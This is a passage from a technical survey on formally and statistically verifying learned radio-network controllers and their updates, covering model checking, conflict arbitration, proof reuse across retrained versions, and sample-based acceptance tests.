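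The proofs apply to controllers that the procedure could retrain until they could be verified, not to an arbitrary vendor controller. They also rely on an exact formula for the spacecraft's motion, with no disturbances, but a certificate for a network slice would have to hold for every permitted combination of arrivals and fading. Marzari and colleagues note that verification over many steps lacks standard benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell how these results would carry over.

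### Probabilistic model checking

The methods so far give a one-in-a-million event the same weight as a daily one. For requirements such as 99.9999% availability, the model needs probabilities. A Markov decision process lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next situation after each action. Once a policy fixes the actions, a Markov chain remains. The probability p(s) of ever reaching a bad situation from s is 1 if s itself is bad, and otherwise

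p(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · p(s′),

where the sum runs over all next situations s′ and T is the probability of moving to each. A model checker such as Storm or PRISM solves these equations numerically, so it does not depend on how often a rare event happens to occur in a simulation.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) applies model checking to neural networks with a tool called COOL-MC. The tool starts from the initial situation, runs the neural network to get an action, and adds the situations that can follow. It repeats this for each new situation until it finds no more. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the property holds. Because COOL-MC only runs the neural network and does not analyse its neurons, the neural network's size matters little. The number of situations limits the method, and the test environments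 were small.

In one of Gross's runs, a language model edited a policy's weights to make its actions match a set of optimal ones more often. The update raised the match rate to 98.4%, but the policy no longer met a requirement about its fuel reserve. Storm detected the violation, and after one more round of editing the policy met the requirement again.

### Switching cells off to save energy

*Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification* (Metere, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses PRISM to study an xApp that puts idle cells on standby. The model has three cells and nine users at fixed places. Each user switches on and off at random, on average staying on for 100 time units and off for 10. A cell can serve up to five users and consumes 1 unit of power when operating and 0.01 on standby.

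Under the policy, a user who switches on joins an operating cell that is within reach and has room. If there is none, the user wakes a cell on standby, and if that is also impossible, the user gets no service. A cell with no users goes to standby.

Metere and colleagues asked PRISM for two quantities. One was the long-run average power, which came to 2.27 units, about 24% less than keeping all three cells on. The other was the lowest probability, over all situations in which a given user is on but unconnected, that this user connects within t time units:

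min P( F[0, t] connected ).

This probability reached 0.97 after 4 time units for seven of the users, but was only about 0.5 after 20 for the other two. Those two can reach only the third cell, which has six users in range and room for five. When it is full, they must wait for one of the five to leave, which takes about 20 time units on average.

Capacity was therefore the critical threshold. The paper shows results separately for two badly placed users. When each cell had room for six users, one of these two was very likely to connect within 4 units, and the first cell stayed on standby almost all the time. With room for only four, service got worse and all three cells had to operate most of the time. Overlapping coverage also saved energy, because a cell can rarely switch off when it is the only one some user can reach.

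An operator can learn little about a real network from the figure of 0.97. In the model, connecting takes one time unit on average, so even a user with one free cell in reach has only about a 0.98 probability of connecting within 4 units. The model also leaves out signal strength and movement, and contains no neural network. Metere and colleagues assume that a learned xApp could estimate how often users switch on and off, and they recommend this kind of analysis before building the xApp. The analysis can expose a bad rule early, but it does not verify the policy that is eventually trained.

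Larger models soon become impractical. If each user can be on or off and connected to one of three cells or none, each has up to eight possible states. Nine users then have up to 134 million combinations, and a tenth multiplies that by eight.

### Assumptions and what voids them

All these proofs depend on a model of the surroundings, which is usually their weakest part because engineers can inspect a policy's weights but can only estimate future traffic, fading and movement. An assume-guarantee statement at least makes this dependence explicit. For the queue, it guarantees that at most 7 packets are waiting if the assumptions have held in every interval so far. The table lists the assumptions and what can happen if each fails.

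| Assumption | How it can fail | Possible queue |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4 packets arrive per interval | Another user moves into the cell and 5 arrive | 9 after three intervals |
| Each block carries one packet | Fading spoils one block in every interval | 8 after three intervals |
| Reports are one interval old | Reports are two intervals old | 8 after five intervals |
| The slice gets the blocks that the policy allocates | An energy-saving xApp limits it to 3 | 8 after five intervals |

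The policy is the same in every row. A base station can easily monitor some of these assumptions by counting arrivals and timestamping its reports. If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds, and showing that it will hold again requires a separate proof. In the first row, the queue returns to 7 within two intervals once arrivals drop to 4 or fewer.

One controller's guarantee can serve as another's assumption. An admission controller might guarantee at most 4 arrivals if the queue held at most 7 packets in the previous interval. The slice policy then guarantees at most 7 waiting packets as long as arrivals stay within 4. This mutual dependence is sound because each guarantee relies only on what has already happened.

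Assumed probabilities can also be wrong, because busy intervals, like lost messages, may come in bursts. The retrained policy, with its threshold at 7, fails after five busy intervals in a row. If 10% of intervals are busy, the probability that the next five are all busy is 0.00001 if intervals are independent, but about 0.066 if each busy interval is followed by another with probability 0.9.

Model checkers can work with ranges when the exact probabilities are unknown. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm's support for such interval models. A wide range can make the resulting bound valid but too high to be useful. For example, if the probability of a busy interval may be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the worst-case probability of five in a row is 0.59.

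### Two controllers in one cell

The last assumption in the table fails easily when several applications control the same resources. Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy always gives the control slice a quota of at least 20 blocks. The policy currently sets that quota at 22, and another slice has 18. An energy-saving application then caps the total at 36, so the base station reduces both quotas by 10%. The control slice gets only 19.8 blocks, even though its policy set a quota above the minimum and the cap may be reasonable for the traffic as a whole.

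In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) studied such a conflict on a working 5G software system with a simulated radio link. The cell had 51 resource blocks and two slices. One agent raised a slice's quota by 2 blocks when latency in the first slice exceeded 18 milliseconds or throughput in the second fell too low. The other lowered the cap on the total by 2 blocks when less than 72% of it was in use. Each agent acted every 5 seconds with no information about the other.

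An arbiter called AURA then checked each proposed change. It admitted a change only if

- the quotas still fitted under the cap and the first slice kept its minimum;
- nobody had changed the same quota or cap in the previous 8 seconds;
- the change was at least 1 block.

The minimum dwell time of 8 seconds must exceed the loop delay, which is the time before a change shows up in an agent's measurements. Otherwise an agent may repeat a correction whose effect it has not yet measured. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang put the loop delay at about 7 seconds. They count the 5-second control period, an estimated 1 second for collecting measurements, and a measured 0.265 seconds for applying the change, and apparently round up the total of 6.265 seconds.

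They state two results and sketch the proofs. Without arbitration, if each agent's correction provokes a larger one from the other, the agents never settle, and the swings are at least 4 blocks with these settings. With arbitration and a dwell time longer than the loop delay, the agents make only finitely many changes and stop close to a permitted division of the blocks, and the first slice keeps its minimum throughout. The argument assumes that the agents' goals are fixed, so a change in traffic can start a new round of changes. It guarantees a minimum quota but no particular latency.

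The table shows averages over five runs of six minutes for each set-up.

| | Fixed quotas | First agent alone | Both agents | Both with AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the cap after settling, in blocks | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Time windows with latency too high in slice 1 | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Time windows with throughput too low in slice 2 | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

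AURA clearly stopped the cap from moving and protected the second slice. But the first agent alone harmed that slice more than both agents did together, so the lost throughput is not evidence that the agents interact harmfully. The evidence for permanent swings is also weak. When the load rose a second time, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs, and only the last reached the predicted minimum of 4.

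Fixed quotas did about as well as AURA for the second slice and better for the first. Latency was poor in every set-up because the simulated radio platform was slow and erratic, so the experiment could hardly show a benefit for the first slice. AURA rejected 548 proposals, 537 because the quotas would have exceeded the cap and only 11 because of the dwell-time rule, which is central to the convergence argument.

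The study did not test learned policies, since both agents followed fixed rules. AURA's checks should still apply to learned policies because AURA does not depend on how an agent reaches its decisions. The convergence result also assumes that the loop delay is no more than 8 seconds. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang applied changes through a file that the base station reloads, and they point out that the delay would have to be measured again in a production system. Their test software will not start an arbitrated run unless the dwell time exceeds the estimated delay, and a live network could use the same check.

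### Tracking what a decision depends on

AURA checks a proposal against the current quotas and cap, but a decision can also depend on a traffic forecast or another application's plans. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) proposes storing each decision as an action together with its assumptions and dependencies. A decision is valid only while its assumptions hold and its dependencies stay within acceptable limits, so one that passed a check a second ago may fail now.

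In one example, an energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, a block of spectrum used by the base station, because traffic is low. Before it does so, a second controller forecasts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. The energy decision is no longer valid, although the model behind it worked correctly. An assurance layer between the controllers and the network could reduce the carrier's power instead, delay the action or reject it. If the carrier is already off, the layer could switch it back on. Service continuity would normally take priority over saving energy.

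It is hard to identify the assumptions behind a neural network's decision. Belter and Głąbowski suggest combining operator rules, a record of the wireless network's state at the time of the decision, explanation methods and past behaviour. When the list of assumptions may be incomplete, the layer would recheck the decision after any relevant change in the wireless network. A policy with an assume-guarantee proof would have an advantage because the proof already lists the assumptions on which its guarantee depends.

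The checks also have to fit into the control loop:

T_decision + T_assurance + T_enforcement ≤ T_control.

An xApp with a 100-millisecond loop that needs 30 milliseconds to decide and 40 to apply the action has 30 milliseconds left for all checks combined. Comparing every pair of N controllers takes up to N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for 20 controllers. Belter and Głąbowski therefore propose comparing only controllers that share a resource and moving slower analysis outside the loop, but they have not built or timed the system.

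## Checking a new version against the proof of the old one

A proof about a policy belongs to one set of weights. The toy policy used earlier to explain verifiers gives a slice the share

0.3 + ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.5)

of capacity when its demand is d, and this share never falls below 0.3 for any demand between 0 and 1. Suppose that retraining changes two of the numbers, so that the new version gives

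0.28 + ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.48).

The new version is a different function, so the old proof alone guarantees nothing about it. It does meet the required floor of 0.25, because its lowest share is 0.28. If retraining had lowered the first number to 0.24, a slice with no demand would have received less than the floor.

Further training can break properties of real agents in the same way. Zangooei and colleagues found this in the larger of two networks for Pensieve, the video-streaming agent. Some queries went from safe to unsafe during training, and a few violations remained in the last copies they checked. The smaller network, with about a quarter of the parameters, had a nearly identical reward curve but quite different verification results, so an operator cannot use the reward to judge whether an old proof still holds.

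Verifying each new version of CMARS from scratch could take up to 70 hours if its 420 queries are run one after another, which is too slow for a policy that changes every day.

### Reusing the search tree

Proving the floor for the old toy policy by branch and bound took three bounding steps, an inconclusive one for the whole demand range and a successful one for each half. For the new version, the verifier can skip the step that failed and go straight to the two halves:

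- For d from 0 to 0.5, ReLU(d) is at least 0 and ReLU(d − 0.48) at most 0.02, so the share is at least 0.26.
- For d from 0.5 to 1, ReLU(d) is at least 0.5 and ReLU(d − 0.48) at most 0.52, so the share is again at least 0.26.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a tool called IVAN, which stores the old search as a specification tree. The root is the whole problem, each split divides a case in two (for example, one neuron active or inactive), and the leaves are the cases that the verifier settled. Together the leaves cover every possible case, whatever the weights are. If the new version passes at every leaf, the property holds. If a leaf is inconclusive, IVAN splits it further, so the method remains complete.

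The worked example for IVAN has two inputs and four hidden neurons. Verifying the old version takes nine bounding steps: four are inconclusive, and the five at the leaves succeed. Verifying the new version from scratch also takes nine, but starting from the old leaves takes only five. IVAN then removes splits that barely improved the bounds for the old version. The first split had achieved little, so IVAN deletes it and one of the two branches below it. The remaining three leaves still cover every case, and the new version passes at all three.

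Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. Its geometric mean speedup over verifying from scratch was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The largest speedup was 43 times, on a query that went from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 because pruning had cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28. Easy queries, which took little time anyway, became slightly slower.

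The speedup shrinks as the update gets larger. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast as verifying from scratch. At 10% it was slower on four of the five networks, and in the worst case it took about 75% longer. They did not test retrained policies. Light fine-tuning may change the weights little enough for the old tree to help. If an operator retrains from a new random start, each neuron may end up with a different role, and reusing the old tree will probably slow verification, although the answer will still be correct.

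Another kind of reuse helps only while the weights stay the same. In the toy policy, the first neuron cannot be inactive while the second is active, because demand would have to be both at most 0 and above 0.5. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents a method that stores such impossible combinations and skips them in later queries. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. The stored combinations stay valid when a later query narrows the input region, but new weights can make an impossible combination possible.

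### The limits of proof sharing

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) introduced templates, which also let verifiers share work between queries. A template is a range of values at some hidden layer for which the verifier has already proved that the rest of the network gives an acceptable output. When a new query's values at that layer fit inside the template, the verifier can stop there. Later work extended templates from one network to its quantised versions.

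In August 2026, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined when this pays. Their model of the speedup is, in simplified form,

speedup = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

where L is the number of layers, k the layer with the template, ρ the share of queries that fit, and c the cost of making and checking templates relative to normal verification. Suppose that c is 0.05 and the template is at layer 3 of 9. If 60% of queries fit, verification is 1.54 times as fast. If none fit, it is 5% slower. A template at an early layer saves more work per query, but fewer queries usually fit.

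In Das and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, the existing method, which puts templates at fixed layers, ranged from 1.91 times as fast as ordinary verification to 14% slower. Much of the variation came from how many neurons stay active or stay inactive across most queries. A template that covers many queries must allow for every neuron whose state is uncertain in any of them, and with too many such neurons the bounds become too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample queries and turns templates off if they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing method.

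The study shared proofs between queries about one image on one network, so it does not measure reuse across policy updates. Its model still suggests that templates would save little for a small radio policy. CMARS has only two or three hidden layers, so there is little computation to skip. The work of making templates would also be spread over at most 420 queries, while Das and colleagues ran 75,000 per image.

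### One proof for a range of weights

A verifier can also prove the property for a range of weights before the update exists. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020) defines an interval neural network, in which every weight and bias is an interval. An ordinary network is the special case where each interval is a single point.

If the toy policy's constant stays between 0.28 and 0.32 and its threshold (0.5 in the old version) stays between 0.48 and 0.52, interval arithmetic on the two halves of the demand range gives a share of at least 0.26 for every combination. Any update inside this box of weights respects the floor, and checking one means comparing two numbers with their limits. If training proposes a constant of 0.27 and a threshold of 0.55, the operator can project the update onto the box by moving it to the nearest point, 0.28 and 0.52.

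Loose bounds make the box smaller than necessary. Interval arithmetic can prove that the floor holds for changes of up to 0.025 in each number, although changes of up to 0.05 are safe.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for the largest box they can certify around the current weights. Updated weights can be projected onto the box whatever the training method or new data. When several requirements apply, the weights must lie in all the corresponding boxes. The largest box may leave plenty of room for weights that the new task does not need to change, so the method can also favour chosen directions. The guarantee concerns an average over a data distribution, such as accuracy, and depends partly on how many samples were available, whereas a floor for control traffic has to hold for every input.

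*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. Engineers list the states in which some action is unsafe and mark the safe actions in each. The method then searches for a box of weights in which the highest-scoring action is safe in every listed state, and projects the weights back into the box after each training step. No such box exists if the starting policy is unsafe. In small grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice, agents learned new tasks and provably stayed safe on the old one. Agents trained with a common alternative, which only penalises changes to important weights, could forget the safety constraints.

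A finite list of states does not suit CMARS well because its 19 inputs vary continuously. The verifier would have to handle ranges of inputs and ranges of weights together, as in the toy example. With at least 2,191 uncertain weights, the bounds would be much looser than in that example, and the certified box might be too small to allow useful learning.

If a box of useful size exists, one proof covers every policy whose weights lie inside it, so each base station that fine-tunes a shared policy only has to check its final weights against the box. An operator subject to the EU AI Act could also use the box to describe its planned updates in advance. However, good weights for new traffic may lie outside the box, in which case projecting them back into it keeps the policy safe but leaves it performing poorly.

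### Retraining under stored certificates

*Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) uses the old proof to guide training without confining the weights to a fixed box. The certificate stores a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. After retraining, a program checks layer by layer that inputs within their bounds still produce outputs within theirs. This takes far less computation than a new search. If the check fails, the verifier tries to prove the property again, and if that fails too, the method adjusts the network.

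Suppose that, for the half of the toy problem with d up to 0.5, the certificate requires the second neuron's input, d − 0.5, to stay between −0.51 and 0.01. After retraining, the input is d − 0.48, which can reach 0.02, so the certificate fails even though the floor still holds. The method can restore the certificate by moving the threshold to the middle of its permitted range, but here that is the old value, 0.5, so the move would undo this part of the update. Pham and Sun can also loosen the certificate first, provided that the property still follows from it. They widen a bound one step at a time and stop as soon as the property is restored, because looser bounds can reduce accuracy. Here, doubling the upper bound to 0.02 would be enough. The share would still be at least 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26, and the retrained threshold could stay.

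They also reduce the need for such repairs. Before retraining, they add 5 or 10 sample inputs from the region each certificate covers, labelled with the old network's outputs, and during training they penalise outputs that leave the stored bounds. The table shows how many proved properties still held after retraining.

| Networks | Properties | Ordinary retraining | With added samples | Full method |
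|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 42 | 37 | 41 | 42 |
| Handwritten digits | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Photographs | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Income prediction | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Most of the benefit came from the added samples, and only one network needed its biases adjusted. The aircraft and income networks had new data similar to the old, while the image networks had to learn new classes. A radio policy usually retrains on traffic that resembles the old traffic, so the aircraft result is probably more relevant. Still, five of 42 proofs were lost, which is too many to skip the check.

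An updated policy can keep all its proven properties and still get worse at tasks they don't cover. When Pham and Sun retrained the digit network four times, adding two digits each time, all 25 properties still held, but overall accuracy fell to 34%. The network got every image of the digits 2 to 7 wrong because no certificate or recent training data covered them. Keeping a fifth of the old training data raised the final accuracy to almost 90%.

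### Bounding the difference between versions

If a new version behaves almost like the old one, it can inherit the old proof. The old toy policy always gives a share of at least 0.30, and the floor is 0.25. If the two versions never differ by more than 0.04 in the operating region, the new one always gives at least 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. In general, if

π_old(x) ≥ L and |π_new(x) − π_old(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X,

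then π_new(x) ≥ L − ε for every x in X. One bound on the difference covers every limit on the policy's output that the old version satisfies with a margin of at least ε, so an operator with fifty such limits needs only one new proof.

Differential verification is the proof of such a bound. Computing each version's range separately does not work well. The old share lies between 0.3 and 0.8 and the new one between 0.28 and 0.76, so the ranges alone allow a difference of up to 0.52. *ReluDiff* (2020) instead pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and tracks the differences layer by layer. In the toy policy:

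- The first neuron is the same in both versions and contributes no difference.
- The second neuron's input rises by 0.02. A ReLU never changes its output by more than its input changes, so the output rises by at most 0.02, which lowers the share by at most 0.02.
- The constant falls by 0.02.

The new share is therefore lower by between 0.02 and 0.04. For two identical networks, this method immediately gives a difference of zero, while subtracting the old range from itself would allow a difference of up to 0.5. *NeuroDiff* (2020) used finer approximations to make the method more scalable, and *DiffRNN* (2020) extended it to recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

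If only the output layer changes, no new search is needed. Ugare and colleagues prove a bound that, for a network with one output, reduces to

size of the change ≤ margin / η,

where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, and η is the greatest possible length of the vector of values entering the output layer. In the toy policy those values are at most 1 and 0.5, so η is about 1.12. The margin is 0.05, which permits a change of about 0.045. Changing the output weights from 1 and −1 to 0.97 and −1.03 has a size of 0.042 and is therefore safe.

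*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) presents a method for verifying networks that keep changing in service. If the weights have changed by less than a tolerance computed earlier, the old result still holds. Otherwise, the method returns to the cases from the old proof and reuses the results for layers that have not changed. The paper's algorithms, which also handle a changing input region, were up to 100 times as fast as verifying the network from scratch.

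A series of updates can use up the margin. After the first update, the argument guarantees only 0.26, so a third version that differs from the second by up to 0.04 might give as little as 0.22. The engineer can compare the third version directly with the first, since the changes may partly cancel. Or the verifier can prove the second version's true minimum of 0.28, which restores some of the margin, but not enough for another change of 0.04.

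### Margins between scores

CMARS picks the allocation with the highest score, so a small change in the scores can switch it to a very different allocation. Suppose the old version gives an allocation of 9 blocks a score of 0.70, an allocation of 1 block a score of 0.66, and all other allocations lower scores. If retraining changes the first two scores to 0.67 and 0.69, the slice loses 8 blocks, although neither score moved by more than 0.03.

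If no score changes by more than ε, one score's lead over another shrinks by at most 2ε. An action therefore still has the highest score if its lead was more than 2ε. In the example, the lead was 0.04 and 2ε is 0.06, so this bound does not guarantee that the action still has the highest score.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε, and top-1 equivalent if they always give the same output the largest score. Top-1 equivalence over a whole operating region is usually too strict for an update. Because scores vary continuously, the top two tie at any boundary where the policy switches from one allocation to another. If an update shifts such a boundary even slightly, the two versions disagree near it. An engineer can relax the requirement by comparing only inputs where the old version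 was confident in its choice.

The new version can respect a floor without always making the same choice as the old one. If the slice needs at least 10 blocks, the verifier can prove that in the old version the best score for 10 or more blocks always exceeds every score for fewer blocks by more than some margin m. If no score then changes by more than m/2, the new version also respects the floor, though it may choose 13 blocks where the old one chose 12.

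Bounding the change in the lead directly is better than bounding the change in each score. In a value-based policy, the scores estimate future rewards, so adding a constant bonus to every reward may raise all the scores by the same large amount. The leads and the choices would stay the same, but a bound on the change in each score would be too large to be useful.

The pairwise queries that Zangooei and colleagues use can also compare two versions of a policy, with the old one in one copy of the network and the new one in the other. With 15 possible allocations, proving that an update never takes more than two blocks from a slice requires 78 queries, each covering both networks. Checking that the new version always gives at least 10 blocks requires only ten queries on that version alone. The comparison is therefore worth running mainly for requirements that refer to the old version, such as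 the two-block limit on losses.

### Updates that break each method

Most of these methods are designed for new weights in an unchanged architecture. The table shows what happens with other changes.

| Method | New input | New action | New neurons or layers | Larger operating region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old search tree | Outside IVAN's scope | Outside IVAN's scope | Outside IVAN's scope | Usable as a starting point, with more splitting |
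| Box of weights | Needs a new box | Needs a new box | Needs a new box | Needs a new box |
| Stored certificates | Need a new proof | Cover the old scores only | New neurons are possible, new layers are not | Need a new proof |
| Difference bound | No counterpart in the old version | No counterpart in the old version | Needs equal depth | Must cover the added part |

Pham and Sun's method can add neurons without changing the old neurons' bounds, because the new neurons receive values from the old ones but send nothing back. But the certificate does not limit the scores of new actions. If a policy gains the option of allocating 0 blocks, the verifier must check that this option is never chosen where the floor forbids it.

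An engineer can sometimes avoid a mismatch in architecture by padding the old version. Adding the new input with a weight of zero leaves the old version's decisions unchanged, so its proof holds for every value of that input. The engineer can also add a new action with a score so low that the policy never picks it. The two versions then have the same architecture, but they may still differ too much for the old proof to help.

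A smaller operating region needs no new proof, because a property that holds throughout a region also holds in every part of it. If the region grows while the weights stay the same, the verifier has to check only the added part.

A change in what an input means is more dangerous because it can't be detected from the network's structure. Suppose the old version divided the number of active devices by 100 and the new version divides it by 200. The input still lies between 0 and 1, but 0.5 now stands for 100 devices instead of 50. Every method in the table would compare the two versions on the same input values, even though those values now describe different situations.

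### Admitting an update

An operator could combine these methods into one procedure that tries the fastest checks first:

1. The engineer compares the new version's inputs, actions, scaling, number format and rule for picking an action with the stored record. If any of them has changed, the engineer restates the properties where necessary and decides which old results still apply.
2. The engineer checks that the assumptions behind the old proof still hold, including the operating region and the versions of neighbouring xApps.
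3. A script runs the new version on all the counterexamples found in earlier versions. This takes very little time, and a single violation is enough to reject the update.
4. The verifier tries to reuse the old proof. It checks whether the weights lie in a certified box, whether the difference from the old version is within the margin, and whether the stored certificate still passes layer by layer. One success is enough to prove the property concerned.
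5. For the properties that remain, one solver starts from the old search tree and another starts from scratch. Running both limits the time lost if the old tree turns out to be a hindrance.
6. If the solvers prove every remaining property, the engineer stores the new proofs, trees and margins with the exact weights, and the version moves on to shadow mode.

If a solver finds a violation at any point, the operator keeps the old version in service. The engineer adds the counterexample to the stored collection and the training data, and retraining starts again.

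Proofs about service over time need an extra check, because they may depend on more than the policy's minimum allocation. In the earlier queue example, moving the policy's threshold from 6 waiting packets to 7 kept the minimum of 3 blocks but let the queue overflow. The proof for that queue used two facts: the policy always allocates at least 3 blocks, and it allocates at least 5 when the last report shows 6 or more packets. If the engineer stores these facts as separate properties, each new version needs only two checks on single decisions, and the proof carries over unchanged if both pass. The version with the threshold at 7 would fail the second check.

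The solvers may also run out of time and return "unknown". That result is not a proof, so the update should not enter service as a verified version. The old version can stay in place while the solvers run longer or the engineer retrains a smaller network. Wei and Liu likewise call for repair after a violation and more computation after an unknown result.

Waiting prolongs poor performance if the old version is handling current traffic badly. When the undecided cases occupy a known part of the operating region, the operator can use the new version where its floor is proved and the old version everywhere else. The floor then holds throughout the region, because each decision comes from a policy with a proof for that input. If the undecided cases are scattered, statistical tests can provide evidence that the update is acceptable, though this evidence is weaker than a proof. An operator that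 admits the update on this basis should record the property as tested, so that nobody later assumes it was proved when checking the next update against this version.

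## Statistical evidence that an update is no worse

When solvers cannot prove or disprove a property, an operator can run the updated policy in many sampled situations and count the failures. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) states the usual guarantee that if sampling ends without a counterexample, the probability of a violation is at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − δ.

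Here ε limits the share of failures among situations drawn in the same way as the test situations, and δ limits the chance that a lucky sample made a bad policy look good. A proof needs neither number, because it covers the whole operating region. But a statistical test works for a model of any size and doesn't require access to the model's weights. It can also directly count late messages, which depend on the channel as well as the policy.

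### How many clean trials

If a policy fails each trial independently with probability p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p = 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. So n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 trials a second | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
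| 1% | 300 | 3 seconds | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 seconds | 2 days |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 5 minutes | 3 weeks |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 3 million | 8 hours | 5.7 years |

A single failure along the way raises the last requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

A machine that receives a command every 10 milliseconds provides 100 trials a second, but these trials are not independent because neighbouring messages often share the same fade and quota. The last column applies if only messages a minute apart are close to independent. An operator could shorten the 5.7 years to three weeks by testing in 100 cells at once, if the cells are alike.

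A large number of decisions can therefore be misleading. *FAROS* (2026), a study of learned slice control in O-RAN, evaluates each controller on 150,000 decisions in 15,000 short runs, but all the runs start from the same 500 points in a traffic trace. If only the starting points count as independent, a test with no failures would rule out failure rates above 0.6%, whereas 15,000 independent runs would rule out rates above 0.02%. The researchers also chose the starting points because they were risky, and they note that the resulting rates do not represent the whole trace. Such a sample is useful for comparing two controllers under stress, but not for estimating the failure rate in ordinary service.

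### Learning from the old policy's records

One way to make an update safer is to let it depart from the old policy only where there is enough data. Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020), at Ericsson and KTH in Stockholm, tried this on antenna tilt, the angle at which a base station's antenna points below the horizon. A steeper tilt gives nearby users more capacity but can leave gaps in coverage. In *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they wrote that the risk of worse service had kept reinforcement learning for tilt out of real networks.

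Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping trains a new policy using only records of the old policy's behavior. It counts how often each action appears in the records in situations like the current one. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must choose that action with the same probability as the old policy. The method gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated return among those that meet the threshold.

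Suppose in some situation the old policy tilts the antenna up 20% of the time, leaves it alone 50% of the time and tilts it down 30% of the time. The records contain 3, 60 and 40 examples of these actions, and the threshold is 10. Tilting up has too few examples, so the new policy still does it 20% of the time. If tilting down looks better than doing nothing, the new policy tilts down the other 80% of the time.

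Vannella and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city network with 21 cells and 2,000 users. One of their old policies was a set of rules already used in a real network. With 100 records, the average reward rose from −0.219 under the rules to −0.151 under the new policy. The best policy they could find scored −0.141, so the new policy closed 87% of the gap. The average over the worst 5% of results also improved, from −0.309 to −0.224.

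The results depended heavily on the threshold, especially for the worst-served cell. A rule-based policy nearly always takes the same action in the same situation, so its records contain little about the alternatives. The published formula for counting similar records adds up their distances from the current situation, so it gives the highest counts where data are thinnest, when it should give the lowest. This may be a misprint. The method is designed to improve an average reward, so even a perfect version would not limit runs of lost messages.

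Later work on antenna tilt also started from something trusted. *Safe RAN control* (2021) cites a follow-up by Iakovidis that combines several old policies with a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions. *Learning Optimal Antenna Tilt Control Policies* (2022) looks for a nearly optimal policy from as few samples as possible, using either existing records or experiments on a test network. *Model Based Residual Policy Learning with Applications to Antenna Control* (2022) trains a correction on top of an existing policy. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization* (2023), Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues trained agents on a simulator, then let them adjust a test network in small steps.

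### Labelling only the disagreements

Four methods from 2026 more directly address whether to admit an update. Their developers tested them on classifiers, language models and graph networks, but not on radio control.

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from the fact that two versions can differ in error rate only where they give different answers. If R is a version's error rate and ρ is the share of cases on which the versions disagree, then

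|R_new − R_old| ≤ ρ.

Both versions can run on live traffic, as in shadow mode, so measuring ρ doesn't require knowing the right answers. If ρ can be shown to be below the tolerance at the chosen confidence, the method, called DISCERN, certifies the update without any labels. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements, and DISCERN divides each result by its probability of being selected so that the sample represents all the disagreements. DISCERN's bounds stay valid however often the operator checks them, whereas repeated checks invalidate an ordinary significance test.

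In a pilot study with a tolerance of 2 percentage points, DISCERN certified 98.2% of harmless updates without labels, using at most 20,000 cases each. In the main experiments, with a tolerance of 1 point, it certified only 56% this way. For the harmless updates with more disagreement, it needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people label every case. It raised an alarm within 5,000 cases for 651 of the 660 updates that cut accuracy by at least 2 points, and never for a harmless one.

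The guarantee assumes that cases are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. The team must also decide whether to label a case before anyone knows its outcome. Choosing cases to review after customers complain would bias the estimate and invalidate the guarantee.

The models in these experiments were classifiers of text, documents and images, and language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Labels are difficult to obtain for a radio policy, because labeling a disagreement requires knowing how the new version's allocation would have worked out, and in shadow mode only the old version acts. The label-free test is easier to apply to radio policies, since the same allocation in the same situation has the same effect whichever version chose it. But a tolerance of 1 percentage point allows 10,000 extra failures per million decisions. Certifying at most one extra failure per million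 would take about three million independent cases without a disagreement, and an update that agrees with the old version that often would change almost none of its decisions.

### Making every group of cases pass

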